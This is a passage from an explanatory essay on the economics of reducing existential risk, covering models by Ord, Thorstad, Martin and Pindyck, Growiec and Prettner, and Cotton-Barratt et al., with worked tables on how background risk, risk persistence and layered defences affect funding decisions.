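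The formula also assumes that *k* doesn't depend on *p*. For the person who thinks the chance of survival is either 5% or 95%, the average rises from 0.0475 to 0.26 if effort moves the log-odds ten times as far in the 5% case, perhaps because nobody has tried the obvious ideas. The penalty for uncertainty then disappears. But if the chance is 5% because nobody knows what to try, effort may achieve nothing in that case, and the average would fall to 0.024.

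### What to ask besides the probability of doom

Two forecasters who both put the risk at 50% may disagree fivefold about the value of extra effort, as the example of 5% and 95% shows. An evaluator should therefore ask each forecaster how likely it is that the outcome is nearly settled, and what the proposed work would achieve if the problem turned out to be easy, hard or in between. Averaging those answers avoids assuming that *k* is constant.

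The evaluator also needs to know how much effort by other people the forecast assumes. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) estimates the risk of an AI takeover at different levels of commitment to preventing one, from 7% under the most ambitious plan to 75% if almost nobody makes a dedicated effort. On these figures, shifting one percentage point of probability from the worst plan to the best would lower takeover risk by 0.68 percentage points. Averaging the plans into a single number would hide the benefit of such a shift, which may be the most useful part of the forecast for a funder deciding between technical research and political campaigning.

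The most direct approach is to ask a forecaster what the risk would be with the project and without it. If the answers are 19% and 20%, the project reduces the risk by 100 basis points, and the evaluator doesn't need to assume anything about how effort affects risk. Assumptions become necessary when the evaluator starts from a different risk. Suppose the project costs $1 billion and the evaluator thinks the risk is 50%. Each basis point then costs $4 million under the fixed-share assumption and $6.3 million under fixed log-odds, so a funder who pays up to $20 million per basis point would support the project under either. At 99%, the costs are $2 million and about $150 million, and the funder can't decide without a view on how effort affects risk.

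## How risk in later centuries changes the value of preventing catastrophe now

Preventing a catastrophe this century achieves much less if another is likely to follow in the next. A funder who knows what a basis point of risk reduction costs still needs to know how much of the future it saves, which depends on how dangerous later centuries will be.

### A model with constant risk

Toby Ord proposed a simple way to estimate this in *Modelling the value of existential risk reduction* (2014). Thomas Adamczewski, writing as Thomas Sittler, set the model out in *The expected value of the long-term future*, and the philosopher David Thorstad extended it in *High risk, low reward*. The model covers extinction only. Every century that humanity survives has the same value, *v*, and every century carries the same risk of extinction, *r*. Humanity survives one century with probability 1 − *r*, two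 with probability (1 − *r*)<sup>2</sup>, and so on, so the expected value of the future is:

*v* × [(1 − *r*) + (1 − *r*)<sup>2</sup> + (1 − *r*)<sup>3</sup> + …] = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

The future is worth four times as much as one century if existential risk is 20% per century, and 999 times as much if it is 0.1%.

If humanity survives this century, it gets *v* plus a future that looks just like the one it faced at the start. Survival is therefore worth *v* + *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*, which simplifies to *v*/*r*. An action that removes a fraction *f* of this century's risk, and has no effect on later centuries, lowers the risk by *f* × *r*. Its value is:

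*f* × *r* × *v*/*r* = *f* × *v*

If every century carries the same risk of catastrophe, halving this century's risk is worth half a century whether the risk is 20% or 2%. Halving a higher risk lowers the chance of catastrophe by more, but the expected future is also shorter, and the two effects cancel. Even eliminating this century's risk adds only *v*, the value of one century.

Cutting risk by a fixed number of percentage points is worth less when risk is higher. A one-point cut is worth 0.01*v*/*r*, which is 0.05*v* when risk is 20% and 0.5*v* when it is 2%. When risk is 0.1%, there are only 10 basis points left to remove, but removing each is worth 0.1*v*, 200 times as much as at 20%. If effort instead adds a fixed amount *k* to the log-odds of survival, its value is about *k*(1 − *r*)*v*, which also falls as risk rises.

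The value of surviving this century is *v*/*r*, where *r* is the risk in each later century. If the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in every later one, surviving this century is worth 1,000*v*, and cutting this century's risk by one percentage point is worth 10*v*. Thorstad takes pessimism to mean a 20% risk per century and concludes that it weakens the case for reducing existential risk. Many people who think the risk is high also think that reducing it has astronomical value, and he argues that these beliefs are hard to combine. A reader of his forum post *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* objected that the estimates he cites, such as Ord's one in six, cover only the coming century. Thorstad agreed that his terminology was a bit misleading on this point.

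Reducing risk now can justify a lot of spending even if its value is far from astronomical. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), Thorstad assumes a population of 10 billion, which makes a century worth a trillion life-years. If risk stays at 20% in every later century, a $1 billion programme that lowers this century's risk from 20% to 19% still saves 50 billion life-years in expectation, at a cost of two cents each. Thorstad's benchmark for the best global health charities is about $100 per life-year. By that standard, a funder could pay up to $50 billion to lower this century's risk by one basis point (0.01 percentage points).

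### Permanent cuts have increasing returns

The results are very different if an action lowers the risk in every century. Removing a fraction *f* of the risk permanently is worth *f*/(1 − *f*) × *v*/*r*, which grows without limit as *f* approaches 1.

| Permanent risk per century | Value of the future | Gain from the last halving | Gain per percentage point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4*v* | | |
| 10% | 9*v* | 5*v* | 0.5*v* |
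| 5% | 19*v* | 10*v* | 2*v* |
| 2.5% | 39*v* | 20*v* | 8*v* |

Halving the risk per century roughly doubles how long humanity can expect to last. Each further halving adds about twice as many centuries as the one before but removes half as many percentage points of risk, so the value per point quadruples.

This makes a divisible project behave somewhat like an all-or-nothing one, because although every step brings some benefit, the programme is worth its cost only if it goes far enough. Suppose that each percentage point of permanent reduction in risk per century costs *v*, the value of one century. Cutting the risk from 20% to 19% gains only 0.26*v*, so a planner who judged each point separately would never start. Stopping at 10% would cost 10*v* and gain 5*v*. The programme would break even at 5%, and by 2.5% it would have cost 17.5*v* and gained 35*v*.

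Rising costs can cancel the increasing returns from reducing risk. If each halving of the risk costs twice as much as the one before, the return per dollar is constant, and if costs rise faster, returns diminish. The value of reducing risk also depends on whether anyone can lower it permanently. Thorstad doubts that institutions founded today will still be reducing risk, directly or through their successors, millions of years from now.

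He thinks people overlook this difficulty when they add up risk over very long periods. Nick Bostrom considered a future in which a billion people live on earth for a billion years, a total of 10<sup>16</sup> lives. He calculated that lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least 100 million lives. This treats the risk over the whole billion years as a single number. For humanity to have even a 1 in 100 million chance of lasting that long, the risk per century would have to be below about 1.8 in a million. If the risk is now 20% per century and would otherwise stay there, achieving Bostrom's seemingly tiny reduction would require cutting it by a factor of over 100,000.

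### How long a reduction lasts

Most projects probably lower risk for more than one century but not forever. At a constant risk of 20% per century, a 10% relative cut is worth 0.10*v* if it lasts one century, 0.18*v* if it lasts two, 0.35*v* if it lasts five, 0.48*v* if it lasts ten and 0.56*v* if it is permanent. Each extra century adds less than the one before because humanity is less likely to survive to benefit from it.

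Rethink Priorities' *How bad would human extinction be?* extends the model to 20 combinations of changing risk and growing value. It finds that making a risk reduction last longer has diminishing returns, and that risk reduction has very great value only if its effects last a relatively long time, which may be implausible.

A longer-lasting cut in risk is worth more in a safer world. At a constant risk of 1% per century, a 10% relative cut is worth 0.1*v* if it lasts one century, 0.96*v* if it lasts ten and 6.6*v* if it lasts a hundred. At first, the gain is almost proportional to the cut's duration.

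Thorstad uses a $250 billion biosecurity programme, an example that Greaves and MacAskill also use, to show how much these assumptions can matter. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who devised the example, assumed that the programme would lower the risk of a biological catastrophe by a relative 1%, and that without such a catastrophe 10 billion people would live on earth for a million years. Under one of their three estimates of biological risk, the programme costs $18 to $50 per life-year.

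| Assumption | Total risk of 20% per century | Total risk of 1% per century |
|---|---|---|
| The cut in biological risk lasts | $7,100 to $20,000 | $18 to $50 |
| The cut covers one century only | $35,000 to $100,000 | $1,800 to $5,000 |

If the reduction in risk lasts only one century, the cost per life-year is five times higher in the dangerous world and a hundred times higher in the safer one. The programme meets the $100 benchmark only if total risk is low and the reduction persists.

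A project lowers risk only for as long as the risk would have been higher without it. If another government would have adopted the same safeguard ten years later, the first government's action adds only ten years of lower risk, even if the safeguard stays in place for centuries.

### If later centuries are worth more

Future centuries may be worth more than this one, because they could have larger populations and better lives. Thorstad models this by letting the value of the *n*th century from now grow in proportion to *n*, *n*<sup>2</sup> or *n*<sup>3</sup>. The table gives the value of a 10% relative cut in this century's risk.

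| Growth in value | Risk of 20% per century | Risk of 2% | Risk of 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* |
| Proportional to *n* | 0.5*v* | 5*v* | 50*v* |
| Proportional to *n*<sup>2</sup> | 4.5*v* | 495*v* | 49,950*v* |
| Proportional to *n*<sup>3</sup> | 60.5*v* | 73,505*v* | about 75 million *v* |

Growth raises the value of cutting risk at every level of risk, but much more when risk is low, because humanity is then likely to survive until the most valuable centuries. Cubic growth could describe a civilisation that settles space in every direction at a steady speed. Thorstad urges caution about the cubic case, partly because demographers expect the world's population to shrink.

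These curves all grow slowly at first, which makes high risk especially damaging. High risk in later centuries matters less if great improvements will come soon. Suppose value instead jumps to 1,000*v* in the next century and stays there. Even at a constant 20% risk, surviving this century is worth about 4,000*v*, and the 10% cut is worth 80*v*. Similarly, *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* (2025), an essay by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, argues that a spacefaring civilisation that lasted only 10,000 years could still create enormous value if, for example, it included vast numbers of happy digital minds.

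### The time of perils

Many people who think existential risk is high expect it to fall. The astronomer Carl Sagan described a "time of perils", in which a civilisation has the technology to destroy itself but has not yet learned to control it. A civilisation that survives this period may be safe for a very long time.

Suppose that the perilous period lasts *N* centuries, including this one, with risk *r* in each. The risk then falls permanently to a lower level, and the safe future that follows is worth *S*. In *High risk, low reward*, removing a fraction *f* of this century's risk is worth:

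*f* × *v* × [1 − (1 − *r*)<sup>*N*</sup>] + *f* × *r* × (1 − *r*)<sup>*N*−1</sup> × *S*

The first part is the gain during the perilous period, which is always less than *v*. The rest is the fall in this century's risk, multiplied by the chance of surviving the remaining perilous centuries and by the value of the safe future. The table uses a risk of 20% during the perilous period and a 10% relative cut this century.

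| Risk per century afterwards | Perils last 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6*v* | 0.9*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.1% | 16*v* | 8.3*v* | 2.8*v* | 0.4*v* |
| 0.01% | 160*v* | 82*v* | 26.9*v* | 3.0*v* |

Preventing catastrophe now has a high value only if the perilous period is short and the later risk is very low. Thorstad's formula gives 16*v* for two perilous centuries and a later risk of 0.1%, though one sentence of his paper gives 160*v*. He compares a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day this weekend with one who has the same daily chance for a year. The first should spend heavily on survival. The second will almost certainly die whatever they do, and might do better to enjoy the time they have.

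If the perilous period is short, pessimism about its risks can strengthen the case for reducing risk. A commenter on Thorstad's forum post showed that the main part of the formula grows with *r* when *r* is below 1/*N*. With two perilous centuries and a later risk of 0.01%, the 10% cut is worth 160*v* if the risk in each perilous century is 20%, but about 20*v* if it is 2%.

Thorstad doubts that such a period of safety is coming. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser, but Thorstad finds little explanation of how this would reduce risk so much. For example, a more united world might care more about existential risk than separate nations do, but India and China each contain over 15% of the world's people, so uniting the world would increase the number of people either government cares about less than sevenfold.

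The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner offers a more detailed argument, which Thorstad considers one of the best. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they shift workers and research from producing goods to producing safety. In his model, existential risk may rise for a while but then falls towards zero if safety work is effective enough. Thorstad objects that risk in the model comes from consumption, while most pessimists worry about technology. Safety technology can be dangerous too, since equipment for deflecting asteroids away from the earth could also direct them towards it. The model also assumes that societies divide their resources in the best possible way, while pessimists usually complain that societies neglect existential risk.

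Space settlement would protect humanity from an asteroid or supervolcano that devastated one planet. But Ord puts all natural existential risk over the next hundred years at about 1 in 10,000, compared with one in six for existential risk from all sources. Thorstad doubts that a colony on Mars would stop a hostile AI system or a carefully planned engineered pandemic. Settlements many light years apart might have time to prepare for a disaster spreading from another star system, but building them would take millennia.

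Thorstad leaves out the possibility that AI itself ends the perilous period, which is a large omission because many people expect safety to come that way. *Charting the precipice* (Bernard 2023), written for Rethink Priorities, examines this possibility and lists 18 premises that the argument for it may need. The premises include the claims that AI systems which do what people intend will be powerful enough to solve the other existential risks, and that the resulting future will be good. Bernard thinks a low credence in the whole argument is reasonable. However, he presents the list as a starting point and accepts that some premises may be unnecessary, so multiplying 18 guessed probabilities could make the argument look much weaker than it is.

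### A small chance of lasting safety

Anyone who gives some credence to lasting safety has to include that possibility when averaging the value of a cut in risk. Suppose a funder is 99% confident that risk will stay at 20% per century forever and gives 1% credence to two perilous centuries followed by a risk of 0.01% per century. The 10% cut is worth 0.1*v* in the likely case and 160*v* in the unlikely one, for an average of 1.7*v*. About 94% of this average comes from the unlikely case. If the later risk in that case were one in a million per century, the average would be about 160*v*.

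One reader of Thorstad's forum post made a similar argument, citing the economist Martin Weitzman's finding that the lowest plausible discount rate dominates over long periods. The reader thought humanity was more than 50% likely to reach a very safe state, through cheap detection of dangerous pathogens, stable institutions and AI systems that block hostile ones. Another reader pointed out that survival is evidence of safety. Suppose the risk per century is constant and equally likely to be 20% or 0.1%. The average risk this century is then about 10%. If humanity survives ten centuries, the chance that the risk is 0.1% rises to 90%, and the average risk falls to about 2%.

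But uncertainty about a constant risk does not raise the value of a relative cut. In both of those worlds, removing 10% of this century's risk is worth 0.1*v*, so the average is also 0.1*v*. A funder who multiplied the average risk removed, about one percentage point, by the average value of surviving the century, about 500*v*, would get 5*v*. That is 50 times too high because it combines the large risk from the dangerous world with the long future from the safe one. The case for astronomical value requires some credence in a single world with both high risk now and low risk later.

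Thorstad conceded that even a one-in-a-million chance of a strong version of the time of perils hypothesis would, on many assumptions, give risk reduction astronomical value. But he noted that a credence of 1 in 100,000 makes the value 100,000 times smaller than certainty would, and that doubts about ethics or about whether the future will be good may shrink it further. He also thought that quantities rarely rise sharply, fall almost to zero and stay there forever, so without a good argument the hypothesis might deserve a credence below one in a billion.

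Other readers thought this was far too low. Humanity's long history suggests that existential risk used to be small, so if it is high now, it must have risen recently. One commenter argued that the risk staying high forever would be just as surprising as it falling again. Another replied that if large changes are rare, the present level is likely to last. The first commenter accepted that, before looking at specific arguments, someone might be 90% to 99.9% confident that no lasting safety is coming. At 99.9%, the remaining 0.1% chance of lasting safety still adds 0.16*v* to the value of the 10% cut if the later risk is 0.01%, which is more than the cut is worth under constant risk. If the later risk is 0.1%, that chance adds only 0.016*v*.

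It also matters whether safety lasts because, as Thorstad noted, risk might fall and then rise again. Suppose that most later centuries have a risk of 0.01%, but one in a hundred, at random, has a risk of 20%. The average later risk is then 0.21%, and the value of the 10% cut with two perilous centuries falls from 160*v* to 7.6*v*. A single later century at 20% would reduce the value much less, since humanity would still have an 80% chance of surviving it. A funder should therefore ask whether new dangers will keep appearing, as well as whether people will solve the present ones.

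Bentham's Bulldog argues that reducing risk remains overwhelmingly valuable despite Thorstad's objections. If there is a 10% chance that near-zero risk is achievable, and a 10% chance that nothing else destroys humanity first, the value falls only by a factor of 100, which hardly matters if the future might contain 10<sup>52</sup> people. One commenter replied that the case now rests on more assumptions, including a technology that can remove all the other risks, and may appeal to fewer funders. Bernard similarly warns that people who rely entirely on the AI version of the time of perils need to be comfortable acting on a probability below 1%. Funders who aren't comfortable with that can still use the constant-risk model, under which reducing risk is very good value if it is cheap enough.

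### Does fear of extinction discourage prevention?

High risk in later periods could also make people less willing to pay for prevention. Growiec and Prettner (2025) argue in *The Paradox of Doom* that people who acknowledge extinction risk become more impatient, because they may not live to enjoy later benefits. This impatience makes long-term investments less attractive, including investments in preventing extinction.

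In one model, a selfish person discounts the future at about *m* + *M* per year, where *m* is that person's yearly risk of death and *M* is the yearly risk of human extinction. Someone who cares equally about all future members of a family of constant size discounts at only *M*, because births offset individual deaths but not extinction. If *m* is 1.5% and *M* is 0.2%, the selfish person's rate is 1.7% and the other person's is 0.2%. If both come to believe that *M* is 0.4%, the selfish person's rate rises slightly, to 1.9%, while the other person's doubles to 0.4%.

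Growiec and Prettner allow one exception, for projects that people believe will lower extinction risk. People can approve such a project and lower their estimate of the risk at the same time. This exception could cover any prevention project whose supporters expect it to work. The model derives discount rates and doesn't include a decision about prevention, but a small extension can test the claim.

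Suppose a danger causes a yearly extinction risk of either 1% or 4%, and other dangers add 1% that nobody can change. If every year of survival is equally good, a future with a total yearly risk of *R* is worth 1/*R* years, which is 50 years in the first case and 20 in the second. The table shows how many years of value different projects would add.

| Project | Danger of 1% a year | Danger of 4% a year |
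|---|---|---|
| Remove the danger permanently | 50 | 80 |
| Remove half of it permanently | 16.7 | 13.3 |
| Remove a tenth of it permanently | 2.6 | 1.7 |
| Lower it permanently by 0.1 percentage points | 2.6 | 0.4 |
| Remove a tenth of it for one year | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Double the value of every year from 50 years on, without changing the risk | 18.2 | 1.5 |

The paradox clearly holds for the last project, which depends entirely on people surviving to enjoy its benefits. It also holds for a small permanent cut to a danger that already exceeds all the others combined. It fails when a project eliminates the danger, because that also removes the reason to discount the future more heavily. A planner who discounted the benefits at the original 5% a year would miss this, because total risk would fall to 1% a year once the project succeeded. The value of permanently removing half of a danger rises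 until the danger is about 1.4 times as large as all the others combined, and then falls.

Growiec and Prettner suggest that this impatience helps explain why societies spend so little on preventing extinction. But they also say political decision-makers mostly act as if extinction risk were close to zero. Where decision-makers do act this way, the risk can't be making them impatient, so today's low spending must have other causes.

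## Budgeting for several risks and several layers of defence

Governments usually approve a public project if its benefit exceeds its cost. This works for a dam, because one dam barely changes a country's income and so doesn't affect whether the next project is worth building. But averting a global catastrophe could take several percent of total consumption and greatly change how well off people expect to be. The value of averting one catastrophe therefore depends on which others society averts. Martin and Pindyck (2015) show in *Averting Catastrophes* that even if every catastrophe on a list is worth averting on its own, society may do best to avert only some of them.

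### Two catastrophes that each halve consumption

In their simplest example, two catastrophes will certainly happen at a known future date unless society averts them. Each halves consumption, so together they cut it to a quarter. Averting a catastrophe costs a fixed share of consumption both today and at that date. The harm from low consumption in each period is one divided by consumption, so a first halving adds 1 unit of harm and a second adds 2.

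If both catastrophes happen, total harm is 1 today plus 4 later, or 5. Averting one reduces the total to 3. Society would give up at most 40% of its consumption for this, because 3 divided by the remaining 0.6 is 5. Averting both reduces total harm to 2 and is worth 60% of consumption. If there were only one catastrophe to begin with, averting it would reduce total harm from 3 to 2 and be worth 33%.

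The presence of another catastrophe therefore raises the willingness to pay for averting one from 33% to 40%, but averting both is worth 60%, not 80%. Suppose that averting each costs 35%:

| Catastrophes averted | Consumption today | Consumption later | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 0.25 | 5.00 |
| One | 0.65 | 0.325 | 4.62 |
| Both | 0.4225 | 0.4225 | 4.73 |

Averting either catastrophe while the other remains is worth 40% of consumption and costs 35%, so each passes the usual test. Yet averting exactly one is best, because once society has done so, averting the other is worth only 33% of the consumption that remains. Society should avert both if each costs less than 33%, and neither if each costs more than 40%.

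### Choosing from a longer list

In Martin and Pindyck's full model, catastrophes strike at random, can recur, and permanently reduce consumption by varying amounts. The best choice depends on γ (gamma), which describes how much more a dollar matters to people when they are poorer. Halving someone's consumption makes an extra dollar count four times as much if γ is 2, as in the example above, and eight times as much if γ is 3.

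Let *w* be the share of consumption that society would pay to avert one catastrophe while the others remain, and let τ (tau) be the share that averting it costs. When γ is above 1, the rule converts both into measures of welfare:

*B* = (1 − *w*)<sup>1−γ</sup> − 1 and *K* = (1 − τ)<sup>1−γ</sup> − 1

Society should then avert the set of catastrophes with the highest score:

score = (1 + the sum of their *B*s) / (the product of their (1 + *K*)s)

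A plan that averts nothing scores 1. Martin and Pindyck summarise the rule as "benefits add, costs multiply". Adding a catastrophe to a plan improves the score only if its *B*/*K* exceeds 1 plus the sum of the *B*s already in the plan, so each addition raises the *B*/*K* that the next catastrophe must exceed.

Dealing with the worst catastrophe first can be a mistake. Suppose γ is 2 and there are three catastrophes, one severe and two milder. Averting the severe one is worth half of consumption and costs a third of it. Averting either of the milder ones is worth three eighths of consumption and costs a fifth.

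| Catastrophes averted | Score |
|---|---|
| One milder | 1.28 |
| Severe | 1.33 |
| Severe and one milder | 1.39 |
| All three | 1.37 |
| Both milder | 1.41 |

A government that could avert only one catastrophe should choose the severe one. If it then kept adding catastrophes to its plan as long as the score rose, it would add one milder catastrophe and stop at a score of 1.39. The best plan scores 1.41 and does not avert the severe catastrophe. When γ is 2, a score of 1.41 means that the plan does as much good as a permanent 41% rise in consumption with nothing averted.

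Ranking by the ratio of benefit to cost would work here but can fail elsewhere. Suppose one catastrophe has a *B* of 8 and a *K* of 0.4, and another has a *B* of 36 and a *K* of 4. The first has the better ratio, 20 against 9, but averting only the first scores 6.4, averting only the second scores 7.4, and averting both scores 6.4. A government can first rule out any catastrophe that would cost more to avert than averting it is worth. After that, as in the knapsack problem, the reliable method is to compare every combination of those that remain.

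The same difficulty arises with many small dangers. If averting each one is worth 2% of consumption and costs 1.5%, society should avert only 17 of them when γ is 2, however many there are. The ordinary test works when projects are few and small. It also works when γ is exactly 1, because a given percentage loss is then equally bad at every level of consumption.

Society can also reduce a catastrophe's frequency without eliminating it. Halving its frequency gives half of *B*, which is worth more than half of *w*. In the three-catastrophe example, eliminating the severe one is worth 50% of consumption, and halving its frequency is worth 33%.

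Martin and Pindyck find that if reducing a catastrophe's frequency in two steps costs the same as making the whole reduction at once, society should normally avert at most one catastrophe partially, and either eliminate each of the others or leave it alone. In the three-catastrophe example, the best plan eliminates both milder ones and makes the severe one about 27% less frequent. This improves the score only slightly, from 1.41 to 1.42. Spreading effort over every danger makes sense if the first reductions are nearly free and complete elimination is prohibitively expensive. Even then, society should reduce each danger by less than would seem best if that danger were assessed alone.

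### Seven catastrophes

Martin and Pindyck apply the rule to seven catastrophes. The last two columns show willingness to pay as a percentage, and "avert" marks the catastrophes in the best plan.

| Catastrophe | Average number per century | Average loss of consumption | Cost of averting | γ = 2 | γ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major pandemic | 2 | 17.5% | 2% | 15.9%, avert | 30.9%, avert |
| Climate | 0.4 | 20% | 4% | 4.8%, leave | 18.0%, avert |
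| Nuclear terrorism | 4 | 5.5% | 3% | 8.6%, avert | 14.1%, avert |
| Bioterrorism | 4 | 3% | 3% | 4.7%, avert | 7.9%, leave |
| Floods | 17 | 1% | 2% | 6.1%, avert | 9.6%, avert |
| Storms | 14 | 1% | 2% | 5.1%, avert | 8.2%, leave |
| Earthquakes | 3 | 1% | 1% | 1.1%, leave | 2.0%, leave |

Averting each of the seven catastrophes is worth more than it costs, whichever value of γ applies. At a γ of 2, the separate values add up to 46% of consumption, but averting all seven is worth only 34%. Averting all seven would cost about 16%, so it also passes the usual cost-benefit test. Leaving out climate and earthquakes is better still, but only by the equivalent of about 1% of consumption.

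Climate enters the best plan at a γ of 4 because a climate catastrophe is rare but severe, and a higher γ gives more weight to severe losses. Bioterrorism and storms drop out of the plan, although averting each is worth more than at a lower γ.

The inputs are rough. Estimates of the yearly chance of nuclear terrorism ranged from about 0.5% to 7%, and the cost of preventing pandemics is a guess. Martin and Pindyck leave out nuclear war and asteroid impacts. The table is therefore better evidence that the choices interact than it is for leaving any particular danger alone.

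### When the catastrophe is extinction

Extinction risks interact in the opposite way. Suppose humanity faces two independent extinction risks, one of 10% and one of 50%. It has to survive both, so its chance of survival is 0.9 × 0.5, or 45%.

| Risk removed | Chance of survival | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 45% | |
| The 10% risk | 50% | 5 points |
| The 50% risk | 90% | 45 points |
| Both | 100% | 55 points |

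Removing both the 10% risk and the 50% risk adds 55 percentage points to the chance of survival, more than the 50 points from adding their separate gains. Removing the 10% risk adds 5 points while the 50% risk remains, but 10 points once it is gone. A government that judges projects separately can therefore reject a good combination. If removing the 10% risk costs as much as the government would pay for 7 points, it looks too expensive on its own but is worth funding alongside the removal of the 50% risk.

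A project's value depends on the proportion by which it raises the chance of surviving the risk it addresses. In an example from the philosopher Elga, humanity has a 4% chance of surviving one catastrophe and a 40% chance of surviving another. Raising the 4% chance to 9% is better than raising the 40% chance to 80%, because it multiplies the overall chance of survival by 2.25 instead of 2.

In experiments reported in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks* (Elga, Zhu and Griffiths, 2025), 2,072 participants divided a budget among several independent risks. They responded sensibly to how far spending could reduce each risk, but spread the money too evenly and gave too little to the risks that humanity was least likely to survive. Emphasising survival probabilities didn't correct these errors. Elga and his colleagues suggest showing decision-makers complete budgets, each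 with its estimated effect on total risk, instead of individual projects.

When all the risks are small, the interaction hardly matters. If the chances of surviving two risks are 90% and 99%, raising the 90% by one percentage point does only 10% more good than raising the 99% by one. If Ord's 3% risk from engineered pandemics and 0.1% risk from nuclear war are independent, removing both lowers the combined risk by only 0.3 basis points more than the sum of the separate reductions. A funder using such estimates can therefore add up the basis points.

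### Why background risk can raise or lower value

In the consumption model, a second catastrophe makes people poorer, so a given percentage loss from the first takes fewer dollars from them, but each of those dollars matters more. When γ is above 1, the greater value of each dollar outweighs the smaller number lost, so background risk makes averting the first catastrophe more valuable. When the risk is extinction, a second catastrophe leaves nobody to benefit from having averted the first, so background risk lowers the value of averting it, just as risk in later centuries does.

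In *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, Martin and Pindyck (2020) add pandemics that kill part of the population without changing the survivors' consumption. They value each death at about seven times average lifetime consumption, which is in the middle of the range estimated from choices such as taking a more dangerous job for higher pay. If γ is 2, a death is as bad as an 88% fall in that person's consumption, and a pandemic that kills 5% of people is as bad as a 26% fall in everyone's consumption.

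Each danger now raises the value of averting the other. In the more dangerous of the two scenarios, pandemics strike about four times a century and kill 4% of people on average, while economic contractions strike every three or four years and reduce consumption by 5% on average. With a γ of 3, society would pay 18% of its consumption to end pandemics and 31% to end contractions. The background risk of contractions accounts for about 35% of the first figure, and the background risk of pandemics accounts for about 17% of the second.

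Pandemic risk raises the willingness to pay to end contractions by about five percentage points, even though pandemics leave fewer people to suffer from contractions. This happens because the model keeps counting the dead as if they were living on a small fraction of everyone else's consumption, on the grounds that their wealth passes to heirs or other people. With these settings, a small percentage fall in consumption counts 15 times as much for a dead person as for a living one. If the calculation counted only the living, pandemic risk would lower the willingness to pay by about half a percentage point.

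The treatment of deaths can't be justified if everyone dies, because nobody is left to inherit. The value placed on a life is also unreliable at that scale, because it is inferred from people's choices about small risks. Martin and Pindyck note that applying it to the US population would give a total of about $3,000 trillion, nearly four times the present value of the country's output over the next 40 years. Their conclusion about pandemics depends less on this value. Even if each death counts for only two or three times lifetime consumption, ending pandemics is worth 4% to 9% of consumption. Their earlier selection rule doesn't hold when catastrophes kill people, so a government has to calculate welfare directly for each combination of catastrophes it could avert.

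What people will pay to avoid extinction also depends on what else they could do with the money. Someone likely to die has little reason to save money, which the economists Pratt and Zeckhauser call the "dead anyway" effect. If only survivors could enjoy the money a project would take, a 50% background risk halves both the gain from removing a 10% risk and the expected value of keeping the money, so willingness to pay doesn't change. If people instead enjoy half their consumption before the danger and half after it, and value both halves equally, removing the 10% risk raises the expected value of their consumption by 5.3% without the background risk and by 3.4% with it. In this second case, background extinction risk lowers willingness to pay, but by less than it lowers the gain in survival.

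### Layers that must all fail

Humanity has to survive every independent risk, but a single risk may have to get past several defences before it causes extinction. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, describe three. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience allows some people to survive a global catastrophe and rebuild. If *c* is the chance that prevention fails, *g* the chance that response then fails, and *e* the chance that resilience fails after that, the risk of extinction is:

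*p* = *c* × *g* × *e*

Suppose an engineered pandemic has a 40% chance of starting, a 25% chance of then becoming a global catastrophe, and a 10% chance of then causing extinction. The extinction risk is 1%, or 100 basis points. The table shows the effect of halving each layer's failure rate in turn.

| Failure rates halved | Risk left | Basis points from the latest halving |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 basis points | |
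| Prevention | 50 | 50 |
| Prevention and response | 25 | 25 |
| All three | 12.5 | 12.5 |

Each halving would buy 50 basis points on its own, and the order makes no difference. But strengthening one layer makes further work on the others worth less, because fewer catastrophes reach them. Suppose each halving costs $600 million and the funder could buy basis points elsewhere for $20 million each. Each halving is worth $1 billion by itself, so all three seem worth buying when assessed separately. But together they cost $1.8 billion and are worth $1.75 billion. The funder should buy only one, as in the example of two catastrophes that each halve consumption.

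To compare layers, Cotton-Barratt and his colleagues recommend asking how many times a funder could halve each layer's failure rate, because equal cuts in percentage points have unequal effects. In the pandemic example, a 5-point cut in the failure rate removes 12.5 basis points of risk if it is made to prevention (from 40% to 35%) and 50 if it is made to resilience (from 10% to 5%).

They conclude that a funder with a large budget should usually pay for all three layers, because the cheapest improvements in any one layer run out. Suppose the first halving costs $100 million in each layer and the second costs $300 million. Spending $400 million on prevention alone leaves 25 basis points of risk, while spending $300 million across the three layers leaves 12.5. A funder with only $100 million should choose one layer. Some layers may not be worth funding at all. The damage from a large asteroid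 impact would almost certainly be global, and little could be done to contain it. Money for deflecting asteroids or securing food supplies would achieve more.

Multiplying the three failure rates gives the right answer only if each later rate applies to catastrophes that have already got past the earlier layers. Separate estimates can miss causes that weaken all the layers at once, such as a war that stops governments from cooperating. Suppose each layer fails 10% of the time when governments cooperate well and 50% of the time when they cooperate badly, and the two cases are equally likely. Each layer then fails 30% of the time on average, and multiplying the averages gives an extinction risk of 2.7%. The true risk is 6.3%, nearly all of it from bad cooperation. Raising the chance of good cooperation from 50% to 60% would lower the risk by about 1.2 percentage points without work on any particular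 layer.

Cotton-Barratt and his colleagues call such causes risk factors, and think it is an open question whether reducing them does more good at the margin than working on specific risks. They also point out that work on one layer of defence can weaken another. For example, travel restrictions during a pandemic might slow research on a treatment.

A funder facing several risks, each with its own layers of defence, needs to combine both kinds of multiplication. Howes multiplies the failure rates of the layers within each risk, subtracts each result from one to get the chance of surviving that risk, and multiplies those chances together to get the overall chance of survival. If two risks have extinction probabilities of 50% and 10%, for example, halving the failure rate of one layer against the 50% risk raises humanity's chance of survival by 22.5 percentage points, while halving that of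 one layer against the 10% risk raises it by 2.5.

Some projects strengthen a layer of defence against several risks at once. Emergency food production, for example, could help people survive the loss of sunlight after a nuclear war or an asteroid impact. If such a project halved both risks in this example, it would raise the chance of survival by 26.25 percentage points, slightly more than the combined gains from halving each risk alone.

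## Setting a society's budget

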